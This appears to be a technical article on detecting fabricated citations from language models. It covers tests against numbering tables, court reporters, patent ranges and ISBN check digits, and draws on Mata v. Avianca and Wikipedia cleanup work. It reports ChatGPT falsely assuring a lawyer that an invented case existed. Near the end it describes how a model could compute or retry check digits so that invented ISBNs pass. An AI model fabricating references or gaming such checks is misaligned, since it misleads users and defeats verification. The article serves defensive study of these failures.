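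Of 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 (82%) named a law that is not in the Thai statute book, and the other 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. A statute checker therefore needs a complete list of laws as well as their section numbers, and checking the law's name may catch more inventions than checking the section. The proportions could differ for stronger models, since two of the weakest produced most of the invented laws.

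Access to a search tool eliminated nearly all invented sections from the 13 proprietary models' answers. It did little for small models that rarely or never used it. Four such models, trained further on Thai text, still invented 2.0% to 23.8% of the sections they cited.

Models seem to invent statutes less often than court cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked exam answers by models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, and judged 14.8% of the references to laws false, compared with 66.9% of the references to precedents. Both models are now old, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate.

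Models that rarely invent citations can still often cite the wrong law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 5,140 legal citations by 15 models. GPT-5.4 judged 1.6% of them non-existent and another 45.2% real but wrong for the claim. If those figures are right, a perfect numbering table would catch only about 3% of the bad citations. A legal expert and two students checked a sample of answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a bad citation. Their check did not separate invented citations from wrong ones.

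Few wrong citations fall outside the table, partly because many are close to the right number. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which articles of two data protection laws covered particular subjects. The models answered 94% to 100% of the direct questions about the European Union's GDPR correctly, but fabricated 60% to 77% of their answers about the Saudi equivalent, whether the question was in Arabic or English. Of the wrong citations to the Saudi law, 40% were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one. The models never gave a Saudi provision the number of its GDPR counterpart, even in 15 answers where a well-known one was available.

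The Saudi law has 43 articles, one of them repealed, so even a random number from 1 to 43 would pass 42 times in 43. A dated table would help only with the repealed article. Alrajeh asked what that article contained, and two of the four answers described contents for it.

Alrajeh recommends looking up every cited article in the official text before showing it to a user, and expects this to expose nearly all the fabrications. This could work, but only if someone also compares the article's subject with the claim, because most of the fabrications would pass a check of the article number alone.

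The measured fabrication rate also depends on how complete the table is. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) checked citations to Ukrainian law against a list of articles gathered from court decisions. With an early list, drawn from about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the citations from four models appeared to be invented. With a later list, drawn from 331 million records, the figure for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%. A fifth system had cited 54 articles that were missing from the early list. Ovcharov looked them up and found that all of them existed, including six consecutive articles on customs offences that the system had cited in answer to a question on that subject.

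A numbering table should come from the text of the law. Some valid articles never come up in court, so a list built from court decisions is likely to have gaps however large it grows.

The check against the later list rejected four of 1,108 different articles. Two were certainly invented, including Article 1522 of a Civil Code that ends at Article 1308. A third was real. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, which is within the code's range but absent from every edition in the legislation registry. The legislature may have repealed it, or the registry may be incomplete.

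### Clauses of standards

A clause number is valid only for a particular edition of a standard. Few clauses of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, have the same number in the 2008 and 2015 editions.

| Clause | ISO 9001:2008 | ISO 9001:2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | Design and development | Awareness |
| 7.5 | Production and service provision | Documented information |
| 7.6 | Control of monitoring and measuring equipment | No such clause |
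| 8.5 | Improvement | Production and service provision |
| 9.2 | No such clause | Internal audit |

A checker can use a numbering table to catch a wrong edition only for clauses 7.6 and 9.2. Clause 7.5 exists in both editions, so a reference to it passes even if the edition is wrong, and an auditor who follows it will find rules about production instead of documents. If the reference gives no year, the checker can't tell which subject the writer meant. ISO's drafting rules require a year whenever one standard refers to a specific clause of another, and a checker can require one too.

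The year is also easy to check. Between 1987 and 2015, ISO published editions of ISO 9001 in 1987, 1994, 2000, 2008 and 2015. "ISO 9001:2012" therefore doesn't exist, and a manual from 2010 can't cite the 2015 edition.

ISO sells the full text of its standards, but its website usually shows the contents page for free. A builder can copy the clause numbers and titles from there. Contents pages often stop at the second or third level, so they may not list a clause such as 7.5.3.2. The program can then confirm clause 7.5 and mark the rest "not checked".

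The paywall limits what even a careful author can verify. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI programming tool, lists corrections to its own references. It had given the wrong clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, in seven rows of a comparison table. It also marks its control numbers from ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an information security standard, as unverified because only secondary summaries were free. This is a single case, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often models invent clauses in standards.

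Internet standards are easier to check, at least as whole documents. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes them free as numbered documents called RFCs, and a public index records which RFCs replace or update earlier ones. A replaced RFC is out of date, while an updated one remains in force with changes. A dated table can distinguish replaced RFCs from updated ones if the record is complete.

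Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how a faulty record of replacements affects language models' ability to find outdated citations. They wrote answers that cited 48 replaced RFCs and asked four models to find the outdated citations. With a correct record, the models caught nearly all of them, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. A lookup in this record finds none of the 24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 23 when it had only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but only one when it also had the faulty record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine.

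Changing the entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Presenting the entry as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5, but also brought back false alarms about documents that later RFCs had updated but not replaced.

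## Checking case reporter and patent numbers against pages and dates

Unlike a Bible verse number, a volume or patent number implies a rough date, because case reporters keep adding volumes and the US patent office issues new patents every Tuesday. A checker can therefore test the parts of a reference against one another as well as against a table.

### Testing a case citation

*Alliant Tax Credit 31, Inc. v. Murphy*, 924 F.3d 1134 (11th Cir. 2019), begins on page 1134 of volume 924 of the Federal Reporter's third series (F.3d). "11th Cir." is the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. A program can run six checks on a citation like this.

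1. Does the reporter exist, and does it print decisions of that court? F.3d prints only decisions of the federal appeals courts, so "924 F.3d 1134 (S.D. Fla. 2019)", which names a trial court in Florida, fails.
2. Had the volume come out when the author wrote? A brief from 2018 can't cite volume 924.
3. Does the year fit the volume?
4. Is the page in the volume?
5. Does a case begin on that page?
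6. Did the court named in the citation decide that case?

The first four checks need only a few facts about each reporter and volume, while the last two need a list of every case with its first page and court.

The year test is loose because many volumes share a year. The third series ran to 999 volumes between 1993 and 2021, or about 36 a year. A random volume number would match a given year about one time in 28. But if a model has learned roughly which volumes date from 2019, its citation could be off by ten volumes and still pass.

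The test also has to allow more than one year per volume. OpenJurist's *924 F.3d*, a free list of the cases in that volume, dates them all to 2019 except *Fath v. Texas Department of Transportation*, which is from 2018. A checker that allowed only 2019 would flag a correct citation to *Fath*. That is one false alarm among the volume's 130 cases, or 0.8%, which is a high rate if fabrications are rarer than that. Other volumes also span two years. Justia's *925 F.2d*, a similar list for a volume in the second series, has mostly cases from early 1991 but includes *Hanchey v. Energas* from August 1990.

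A volume's page numbers can have gaps. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports*, the second part of volume 583 covers pages 133 to 446 and 1110 to 1209. A table that stored only the last page would accept numbers in the gap, so it should store each run of pages separately.

Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, which scanned the printed reporters, is a good source for first pages. According to the project's *What data do we have?*, people reviewed the names, citations and dates in its data, but the text of the opinions comes from unreviewed machine scanning. The project's *888 F.3d* labels the list for the third series 1990–2019, so a builder needs another source for the series' last two years and everything since.

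Court names need the same cleaning as reporter abbreviations. OpenJurist assigns nine cases in volume 924 to the "Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia", but the D.C. Circuit, a federal court, decided them. The District's own Court of Appeals is a different court. A program that compared the names literally would report the wrong court for all nine.

### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

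Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a response arguing that an airline's bankruptcy had suspended that limit. The main case they cited was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which ChatGPT had invented.

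| Test | Result for *Varghese* |
|---|---|
| Reporter and court | Pass: F.3d prints Eleventh Circuit decisions |
| Volume published by March 2023 | Pass |
| Year fits the volume | Pass: volume 925 contains decisions from June 2019 |
| Page in the volume | Pass |
| A case begins on the page | Fail: page 1339 is inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins on page 1291 |
| Court of the case on that page | Fail: the D.C. Circuit decided *J.D. v. Azar* |

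The Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2019) gives the date of the judgment in *J.D. v. Azar* as 14 June 2019. *Varghese* therefore passes every test that treats the volume as a whole but fails both tests that require knowing what is on the page. The wrong court is a second sign of trouble, but a checker can find it only by looking up the case on page 1339.

*Varghese* was one of several fake cases. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the ruling that penalised the lawyers, P. Kevin Castel (2023) identified what is actually printed at nine invented reporter citations. Some came from the lawyers' filing and others from the fake *Varghese* opinion, which ChatGPT had filled with more fake precedents.

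| Invented citation | What is printed there | Begins on that page? | Court matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, from p. 1291 | No | No |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from p. 352 | No | No |
| *General Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley*, from p. 709 | No | No |
| *BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *652 West 160th*, from p. 455 | No | No |
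| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, from p. 1269 | No | Yes |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, from p. 1235 | No | Yes |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | Yes | Yes |
| *Hyatt*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief orders in other cases | Yes | Yes |
| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* | Yes | Yes |

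The reporter, volume, year and page-range tests catch none of the nine. The first-page test catches six, and the court test catches four of those six. *Holliday*, *Hyatt* and *Petersen* pass every test, and only their names identify them as fake. The model also added plausible pinpoint pages to five of the citations, each between three and 17 pages after the supposed first page.

The court test is more useful for catching a real case attributed to the wrong court, which the first-page test misses. The fake *Varghese* opinion, for example, cites a real case, *In re PPI Enterprises*, 324 F.3d 197, with the right name, volume and page, but assigns it to the Second Circuit when the Third Circuit decided it.

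The year test would have caught a slip by Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, who gave the year of *Varghese* as 2009 in a later declaration. Volume 516 contains cases from 2008, so volume 925 cannot be from the following year. The test is good at finding this kind of mistake, a mistyped digit in a citation whose other parts are consistent.

The fake opinions also carried docket numbers, which courts assign when a case is filed. *Varghese* had 18-13694, *Miller* 98-7926 and *Petersen* 10-0542. The first two digits give the year of filing, which for all three is shortly before the supposed decision, so the dates are consistent. All three numbers belong to real, unrelated cases. Courts assign docket numbers in sequence and leave few unused, so an invented docket number is far more likely to match a real case than an invented page number is to match the first page of one. A docket number's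 existence is therefore little evidence that the cited opinion is real.

*Petersen* also had a parallel citation, a second reference to the same decision in another series. This was 2012 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 17409, a Lexis database number that belongs to *United States v. Baker*, a decision from Michigan. The printed page belongs to *ISS Marine Services*, a decision from Washington. *Petersen* had passed all six tests, and looking up each citation separately would not have caught it because both lead to real cases, but checking that they lead to the same case would have.

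Schwartz testified that he entered the *Varghese* citation on a free website, found nothing, and told himself, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." The first excuse fails because the citation is to the main text of the Federal Reporter, which consists of published opinions that any legal database should have. Castel criticised the lawyers for never explaining how a case supposedly in that reporter could be impossible to find. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, he got the reply that the case "does indeed exist".

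### The density of one volume

How many invented page numbers should the first-page test catch? For volume 925 itself the answer would need its full list of cases, but the volume before it will do. OpenJurist lists 139 opinions in volume 924. Nine of the entries repeat a case under a second name. For example, *Brooks v. Johnson* and *Altony Brooks v. Captain Jacumin* both start on page 104. That leaves 130 distinct first pages, the last of them page 1370, so the density is at most

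130 / 1370 ≈ 0.095

The final case runs past page 1370, which lowers the figure very slightly. A random page number would therefore match the first page of a case about 10% of the time, close to the rough estimate of 0.1 for a volume whose opinions average ten pages. Other volumes are probably similar, since OpenJurist lists 134 opinions in *516 F.3d* and 135 in *926 F.3d*.

Near misses fail even more often. No two cases in volume 924 begin on consecutive pages, so a first page that is off by one always fails, whereas a Bible verse that is off by one usually passes.

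Adding the court lowers the density much further. Only nine of the 130 cases come from the Eleventh Circuit, so a random page labelled "11th Cir." passes both tests with a probability of

9 / 1370 ≈ 0.007

or about once in 150 tries. If ChatGPT had picked pages at random, all nine invented citations in *Mata* would very likely have failed. Three passed. The right probability differs from one volume and court to another, but even at 2% for each citation, three or more passes in nine would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The model had probably met these combinations of volume, page, court and year in its training text and reproduced them with the wrong names. Nine citations from one chatbot in 2023 can't give a reliable catch rate. They are enough to show that a density calculation can be badly optimistic.

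The count has to use first pages rather than cases. Justia lists 1,066 opinions in volume 925 of the *second* series, which would make it look several times denser than volume 924. Many of them share page 415, where the reporter prints a table of cases decided without a published opinion. The table counts as a single first page, but an invented citation to that page matches a long list of real cases, and a checker then has to search the whole list for the name.

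First-page density is also irrelevant to short citations. A citation such as "924 F.3d at 1140" can point to any page of opinions in the volume, because each of those pages belongs to some case. Once the parser has linked the short form to its full citation, the checker can check whether page 1140 falls between that case's first page and the start of the next case.

### Neutral citations and database numbers

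Many courts now number their own decisions with neutral citations, which people can use without referring to a publisher's volume. In [2019] UKSC 41, the UK Supreme Court's decision on the suspension of Parliament, the parts are the year, the court and the judgment's place in that year's sequence. A checker can reject "[2005] UKSC 3" because the court opened in 2009, and "[2019] UKSC 412" because the court gives fewer than a hundred judgments in a year. But almost every number within the range for a given year belongs to a real judgment, so an invented citation in that range will nearly always pass.

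Illinois builds its neutral citations differently, using the docket number. ChatGPT's invented *Shaboon v. Egyptair* in the *Mata* filing had the citation 2013 IL App (1st) 111279-U, which means an unpublished ("U") 2013 decision of the Illinois Appellate Court's first district. The first two digits of 111279 mean that the appeal began in 2011. A checker can confirm that the district exists and that the appeal began before the decision, but *Shaboon* passes both tests.

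Unpublished American decisions often have no reporter page, so lawyers cite them by a number assigned by a commercial database. A filing in *Mata* cited two invented decisions by Westlaw number: *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, 2019 WL 4639462 (Tex. App. Sept. 25, 2019), and *Estate of Durden v. KLM*, 2017 WL 2418825 (Ga. Ct. App. June 5, 2017). A Westlaw number contains a year and a serial number but no court or page. Someone without a subscription can read the year but can't look up the serial number. The lawyers who filed these citations couldn't look them up either, because their firm had no account with Westlaw or its main competitor, Lexis.

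*Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases*, a February 2026 post on Practice Source, reports that most of the newest filings with fabricated citations in Charlotin's database contained at least one false Westlaw number. The writer found no invented Lexis numbers, but this was a quick look that the writer didn't claim was thorough, and *Petersen* carried a Lexis number that belonged to another case. The post was prompted by *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer accused of filing fabricated citations complained that he couldn't verify proprietary ones, although he had access to Westlaw at a nearby law library during opening hours.

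An outsider can still run a few partial tests.

- **The year.** The year in the Westlaw number should agree with the date in brackets.
- **The day of the week.** Courts seldom issue opinions at weekends, and a date picked at random falls on one 29% of the time. *Martinez* has a Wednesday and *Durden* a Monday, so both pass.
- **The serial number.** Database numbers tend to rise through the year. The real decision at 2012 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 17409 is from 13 February, which implies about 400 new numbers a day. A number that low would be suspicious on a decision dated October. The order is only approximate, because the services also add older decisions later, so a mismatch calls for a closer look and proves nothing.
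- **The docket number.** The usual American citation rules require one for an unpublished case. *Martinez* and *Durden* had none. With a docket number, anyone can search the court's own records and compare the parties' names.

None of these can confirm that a Westlaw number is real, so without a subscription it stays "not checked". False citations elsewhere in the same filing give a reader reason to suspect the Westlaw numbers, but as Practice Source points out, they don't show which numbers are fake or which cases are worth paying to read.

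The post suggests that Westlaw and Lexis could let anyone confirm a number for free, or that courts could require lawyers to attach a copy of each unpublished case. Federal appeals courts already require copies of opinions that are not in a publicly accessible database. But a copy doesn't prove that a case exists. Castel (2023) demanded copies of the missing cases from Mata's lawyers, and wrote in *Order to Show Cause* that six of those they produced appeared to be bogus decisions with bogus quotations. Invented text would be less likely to pass a lookup in a public database.

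### Patent numbers

A full patent reference has a country code, a number, a kind code and usually a date. The PageRank patent is US 6,285,999 B1, issued on 4 September 2001. The kind code shows the type of document. On a modern US patent, B1 means that the patent office had not published the application before granting the patent, and B2 means that it had.

The kind code has to fit the rest of the reference. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gave B1 and B2 these meanings in January 2001. Before then it used them for certificates issued after re-examining a patent, so "US 5,000,000 B2", with a number from 1991, is worth flagging but might be correct. In Europe the code also affects what share of the numbers are assigned. A European application keeps its number if it becomes a patent, but the code changes from A to B. Many applications are never granted, so a number that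 is real with an A may be unassigned with a B.

The prefix on a patent number also matters, because the USPTO numbers several types of patent separately. Utility patents, which cover ordinary inventions, have no prefix. Design patents start with D, plant patents with PP and reissued patents with RE. If a parser drops the D from D700,000, a design patent from 2014, it gets utility patent 700,000, which dates from 1902. That patent exists, so a check for existence alone would pass it, but the date would be off by more than a century.

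A checker can test a patent's date by comparing its number with the range issued that year. USPTO's *Table of issue dates and patent numbers, for patents issued since 1836* (2002) lists the first number of each type for every year, and the office has updated the list since. The first utility patent of 2001 was 6,167,569 and the first of 2002 was 6,334,220. The PageRank patent's number falls between them, so a reference that dated it to 2003 would fail. Utility patent numbers have now passed 12 million, and even the busiest year accounts for about 3% of them, so a random number would rarely fit a given year.

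A full issue date makes the test much more precise. Modern patents are issued on Tuesdays, so a date that falls on any other day is wrong. In 2012 the patent office used about 4,900 utility patent numbers a week, so an exact date narrows the possible numbers to a few thousand.

The same table helps measure density, the share of available numbers that became patents. Subtracting a year's first number from the next year's gives how many numbers were available, and the office's annual totals show how many of them became patents.

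| Year | First number | First number of the next year | Numbers available | Utility patents issued | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8,087,094 | 8,341,762 | 254,668 | 253,155 | 99.4% |
| 2015 | 8,925,112 | 9,226,437 | 301,325 | 298,446 | 99.0% |

The 2012 total is the USPTO's, as given in the National Law Review's *Millions of U.S. Patents, Follow-Up Re*. The 2015 total is preliminary and comes from Patent Librarian (2017), a patent research blog. Preliminary totals can change as the office withdraws patents, but only a little. For 2012, Patent Librarian's *US Patent Statistics for 2012* (2013) gave 253,178, which is 23 more than the later figure and results in the same density.

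Withdrawn patents account for the gaps in US patent numbers, and the USPTO's notes on number ranges list only two series with gaps from another cause. The X series covers the roughly 10,000 patents from before July 1836, some of which the office lost in a fire. The office assigned those numbers long afterwards, and its manual for examiners, USPTO's *901.04 U.S. Patents*, instructs them not to cite the numbers. The other series, defensive publications with a T prefix, has gaps because the office numbered them in batches instead of one continuous run.

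At these densities, a patent checker that reports only "found" or "not found" is close to useless against invention, however complete its database.

The date helps more if the model can't match numbers to years. ChatGPT matched the volume to the year in all nine of the *Mata* citations, and patent numbers rise just as steadily over time, so a model could learn to match them too. A checker should still compare the patent's number with its date, because this takes almost no effort, and then compare the title, inventor and owner with the patent's first page.

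A patent's title is a more reliable check than its owner. People often describe PageRank as Google's patent, but the owner printed on it is Stanford University, where Larry Page invented the method. Companies also buy and sell patents, so the current owner may differ from the one on the first page. A strict comparison of owners would therefore reject many genuine references. The title stays the same when ownership changes. PageRank's is "Method for node ranking in a linked database", and a patent number invented by a model is unlikely to belong to the patent with that title.

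A slightly wrong number is harder to catch than a random one. The USPTO has long sorted each week's patents by subject before numbering them, so the patent numbered next to PageRank's is the same kind of document, has the same issue date, and may well concern databases too. A reviewer who only glanced at the title could mistake it for the right one.

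## Check digits in book numbers and other identifiers

Book numbers are harder to invent than patent numbers, because the last digit of an International Standard Book Number (ISBN) is a check digit. A fixed formula determines it from the other digits, so a computer can catch most copying errors without checking a catalogue.

### The two ISBN formulas

ISBNs assigned since January 2007 have 13 digits. To test one, multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3, starting with 1, and add up the results. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the total is

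9 + 3·7 + 8 + 3·0 + 3 + 3·0 + 6 + 3·4 + 0 + 3·6 + 1 + 3·5 + 7 = 100

so the number passes.

Older ISBNs have ten digits. Multiply the first digit by 10, the second by 9 and so on down to 1, and the total must be a multiple of 11. The last place sometimes needs the value 10, which publishers print as X. The ten-digit number for the same book is 0-306-40615-2, and its total is

10·0 + 9·3 + 8·0 + 7·6 + 6·4 + 5·0 + 4·6 + 3·1 + 2·5 + 2 = 132 = 12·11

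The table shows what happens to these two numbers after a copying error.

| Number | Error | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 978-0-306-40815-7 | 6 changed to 8 | 106 | Fail |
| 978-0-306-40165-7 | 6 and 1 swapped | 90 | Pass |
| 0-306-40165-2 | 6 and 1 swapped | 127 | Fail |

Both formulas catch every error in a single digit. In a 13-digit number, changing one digit by *d* changes the total by *d* or 3*d*, and neither is a multiple of 10 when *d* is between 1 and 9. The 10-digit formula also catches every swap of two neighbouring digits. The 13-digit formula misses a swap when the digits differ by 5, as 6 and 1 do, because the total then changes by 10. If all pairs of unequal digits were equally common, it would miss one swap in nine.

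### How often an invented ISBN passes

If a model invents a 13-digit ISBN by writing 978, nine plausible digits and a last digit without doing the arithmetic, the number has a 1 in 10 chance of passing, because only one of the ten possible last digits is right. For a ten-digit ISBN the chance is 1 in 11. The check therefore catches about 90% of numbers invented this way. A preference for certain digits makes little difference. A model that ended every ISBN in 7 would still be right about one time in ten, as long as the earlier digits varied.

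This is much better than the range test on Bible verses, which 87% of guesses from 1 to 30 passed in an average chapter. A model can learn the usual length of a chapter, but knowing the range of ISBNs doesn't help it guess the last digit. A verse number that is slightly wrong usually passes the range test, while an ISBN with one wrong digit always fails the check. An ISBN with two wrong digits passes about one time in nine.

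The rest of an ISBN also has some structure, but it is less useful for checking. The group number after 978 stands for a country or language area, such as 3 for the German-speaking countries and 7 for China. The groups in use by March 2026 cover about 94% of the numbers that start with 978, so testing the group alone would catch few invented numbers. The newer prefix 979 has four book groups, for the United States, France, South Korea and Italy, which cover only 13% of its possible numbers. The next part of an ISBN identifies the publisher, and a checker with the international register of publishers can compare it with the publisher named in the reference.

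A correct check digit proves nothing about the book's title or author, because the formula uses only the digits of the number. A reference to *Moby-Dick* with the number 978-0-306-40615-7 would pass the check. In 2008 a contributor to the German-language Wikipedia found 21 articles about castles that contained the same book reference, with the number 0-00-322171-7. The check digit is correct, but the contributor concluded that no such ISBN existed.

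The 90% figure also applies only to numbers that a model makes up. A real ISBN that the model has memorised and attached to the wrong book always passes. A catalogue lookup should catch many of the invented numbers that pass, because most valid numbers probably belong to no book. There are a billion valid numbers under 978 alone, and the United States, by far the largest user of ISBNs, had registered only about 39 million by 2020.

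### An accidental detector on Wikipedia

In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at a hacker conference in Hamburg on 27 December 2025, Mathias Schindler described how he accidentally built a detector of AI-written text. He had wanted to find and repair broken ISBNs in Wikipedia, so he wrote a tool, with help from Anthropic's Claude, that flagged ISBNs in articles that failed the check-digit formula. He expected mostly typing errors, but he also found passages written by language models that contained invalid ISBNs.

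Schindler then contacted the editors who had not disclosed the origin of this text when they added it. Many had wanted to help and did not understand that a chatbot's answer needs checking. This could easily happen because Wikipedia marks unsupported statements with "citation needed", and a chatbot will readily supply a title, an author and an ISBN for the missing citation.

Schindler's written summary of the talk gives no counts of the ISBNs he tested or the AI-written passages he found. The case is therefore good evidence that a check digit can expose fabricated references in practice, but not of how often it does. Searching for failed ISBNs also misses AI-written passages whose ISBNs are all valid or that cite no books.

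A repair tool that only recalculates the last digit of a fabricated ISBN would produce a valid number for a book that doesn't exist and remove the sign that something was wrong. Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing", a guide by volunteers who clean up such text, warns more generally that correcting surface faults without looking for deeper problems can make detection harder. Someone who finds a bad ISBN should look up the book first, and read the surrounding passage if the book can't be found.

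Contributors to the German-language Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 to ban text generated or edited with language models, according to Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that supports the encyclopedia. The ban allows AI tools that look for errors.

### Real books with invalid ISBNs

People were getting ISBNs wrong long before chatbots. The contributor who noticed the castle articles had scanned a copy of the whole German-language Wikipedia from October 2008 and flagged more than 1,500 ISBNs. Some were false alarms because the program didn't accept a lower-case "x" as the last character, and dozens of these came from the article on Rasputin. Other numbers were too short or too long.

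Many of the remaining errors had a single cause. The article on Franz Kafka gave the number 3-939511-56-4, which fails the 10-digit formula but passes the 13-digit one with 978 in front. Someone had evidently shortened a 13-digit ISBN by dropping the prefix without recalculating the check digit. The contributor's first two days of corrections include ten 10-digit numbers with a wrong check digit. Nine of them become valid when 978 is put back, whereas chance would account for about one. A checker should try adding 978 before it flags a 10-digit ISBN.

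Other invalid numbers are printed on the books themselves. Schindler pointed out that some publishers don't know about the check digit and add one to their previous ISBN. Such a publisher would follow 978-0-306-40615-7 with 978-0-306-40615-8, which is invalid. The next number should be 978-0-306-40616-4. An author who copies the misprinted number has cited the book correctly, but the number will still fail the check.

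The Library of Congress's *020* (2013), the part of its cataloguing format that deals with ISBNs, provides a separate place for cancelled and invalid numbers. A sample record lists several bindings of one book, including one with the number 0-87779-010-5, whose total is 272, which is not a multiple of 11. In this format, a number is "structurally invalid" if its length, structure or check digit is wrong, and "application invalid" if it is printed on the book but belongs to something else. A check-digit test can detect only the first kind.

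Library software can also accept invalid numbers. *Validate ISBN when cataloguing bibliographic records* (Amohia, 2022) proposed an optional ISBN check for Koha, a free library system, that lets the cataloguer correct a failed number or bypass the warning. A reference checker can likewise search for an invalid number exactly as written. WorldCat, a shared catalogue of libraries around the world, often indexes books under their misprinted ISBNs, so a match there would clear the reference.

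Publishers also reuse valid numbers by mistake. Scholastic gave 0-590-76484-5 to a *Ninja Gaiden* novel in 1990 and to a book called *Wacky Laws* in 1997. The number passes the check, but a catalogue might return either title. It is normal for one work to have several ISBNs, since the hardback, paperback and e-book each need their own.

These errors matter most where fabrications are rare. If 0.4% of references are fabricated and 1% of the genuine ones have a misprinted or mistyped ISBN, a check that catches 90% of fabrications will flag mostly genuine references, and only about 27% of those flagged will be fabricated. These rates are illustrative, and a checker can reduce false flags by restoring missing prefixes and looking up known misprints.

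### Which identifiers have a check digit

Most of the references that lawyers and theologians use have no check digit, and neither do the most common identifiers for scientific papers.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Check digit? |
|---|---|---|
| ISBN | An edition of a book | Yes |
| ISSN | A journal or other serial | Yes |
| ISMN | A piece of printed music | Yes |
| ORCID iD | A researcher | Yes |
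| DOI | Usually an article or book | No |
| PubMed number | A biomedical paper | No |
| European patent application number | An application | Yes |
| US patent number | A granted patent | No |
| Brazilian court case number | A case | Yes, two digits |
| US reporter citation, docket number or Westlaw number | A case or decision | No |
| Verse, statute section or standards clause | A place in a text | No |

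Brazil's two check digits protect better than one, because a random pair is right only about one time in a hundred. The European Patent Office's check digit is of limited use because people usually cite a patent by its publication number, which has no check digit. An ISSN can help expose an invented journal, but it can't be used to check the volume, page or title of an article in a real one.

A DOI occasionally contains an identifier that can be checked. The scientific publisher Springer, for example, includes the ISBN in the DOIs of many of its books. The DOI of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* is 10.1007/978-0-387-84858-7, and the part after the slash passes the 13-digit formula. If a model invented a DOI of this kind, the check digit would also have to be correct for the DOI to pass.

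PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, numbers its records in sequence from 1 with no check digit, so a wrong number, even a very small one, can lead to a real paper. The Signpost's *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited in "List of…"* (2026), an opinion piece in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes a search for misplaced PubMed citations. The writer collected the titles of papers 1 to 1,000, searched Wikipedia for articles that contained them, and had Claude remove articles to which the paper might plausibly be relevant. Hundreds of articles remained. Paper 9, a study of rat livers, appeared in a list of Disney television films, and paper 400, on photosynthesis in algae, appeared in a list of Chicago's tallest buildings.

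As with patents, all these references would pass a check that only looked up whether the identifier exists. If these numbers had included a check digit, Wikipedia's software could have rejected most of them as editors entered them.

The writer blamed ChatGPT, but readers soon found a better explanation for many of the cases. The rat-liver reference dated from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. One reader traced the problem to an old bug in VisualEditor, a Wikipedia editing tool, and noted that a filter had been tracking it since April 2019. Another had compared older articles with AI-written ones and found PubMed numbers much more common in the older ones, though other differences between the articles could explain that. Some of the references may still have come from chatbots, but anyone who suspects this should first check the date of the edit.

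### Models that calculate the digit

Schindler claimed that models often get check digits wrong, but added "for now". The arithmetic is easy for a model that can run code. The free Python module pyisbn generates check digits as well as testing them, and a model could write the few lines needed without it. A model that works through problems step by step can also do the sum in its text. If a model invents the first 12 digits and calculates the last, the number always passes, so the check catches none of these inventions instead of 90% of them.

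This can happen without intent to deceive. A user might ask for a complete reference with a valid ISBN, or a program might return failed numbers to the model and ask it to try again. There are only ten possible last digits, so a model that changes only that digit will find the right one within ten attempts. Training that rewards a model for passing the check could have a similar effect.

The check-digit formula doesn't prevent fabrication because it was designed to catch accidental errors. Anyone can work out a valid number from the published rule, but a digital signature requires a secret key, so knowing the method is not enough to forge one. Publishers could in theory sign their book numbers, but a signature is far too long to print as one extra digit, and the millions of books already in libraries would still have only an ISBN.

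Wrong check digits will remain a useful warning even if newer models stop producing them, because articles that people wrote with older chatbots keep their invalid ISBNs until someone corrects them. A tool like Schindler's can still find these ISBNs.

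## Measuring how many fabricated references the checks catch

In *Mata*, the first-page test caught fewer invented citations than expected from the density of cases in a volume. To measure how many of a model's invented citations a check catches, someone has to collect a sample of them and look each one up.

### Collecting and labelling a sample

1. Ask the models for references of the kind the checker will face, such as cases for a legal brief. Keep every reference, including malformed ones, with the prompt and the exact model version.
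2. Have a person look up each reference without seeing the checker's result. Record separately whether the named source exists and whether the number belongs to it, and allow "unresolved" as an answer.
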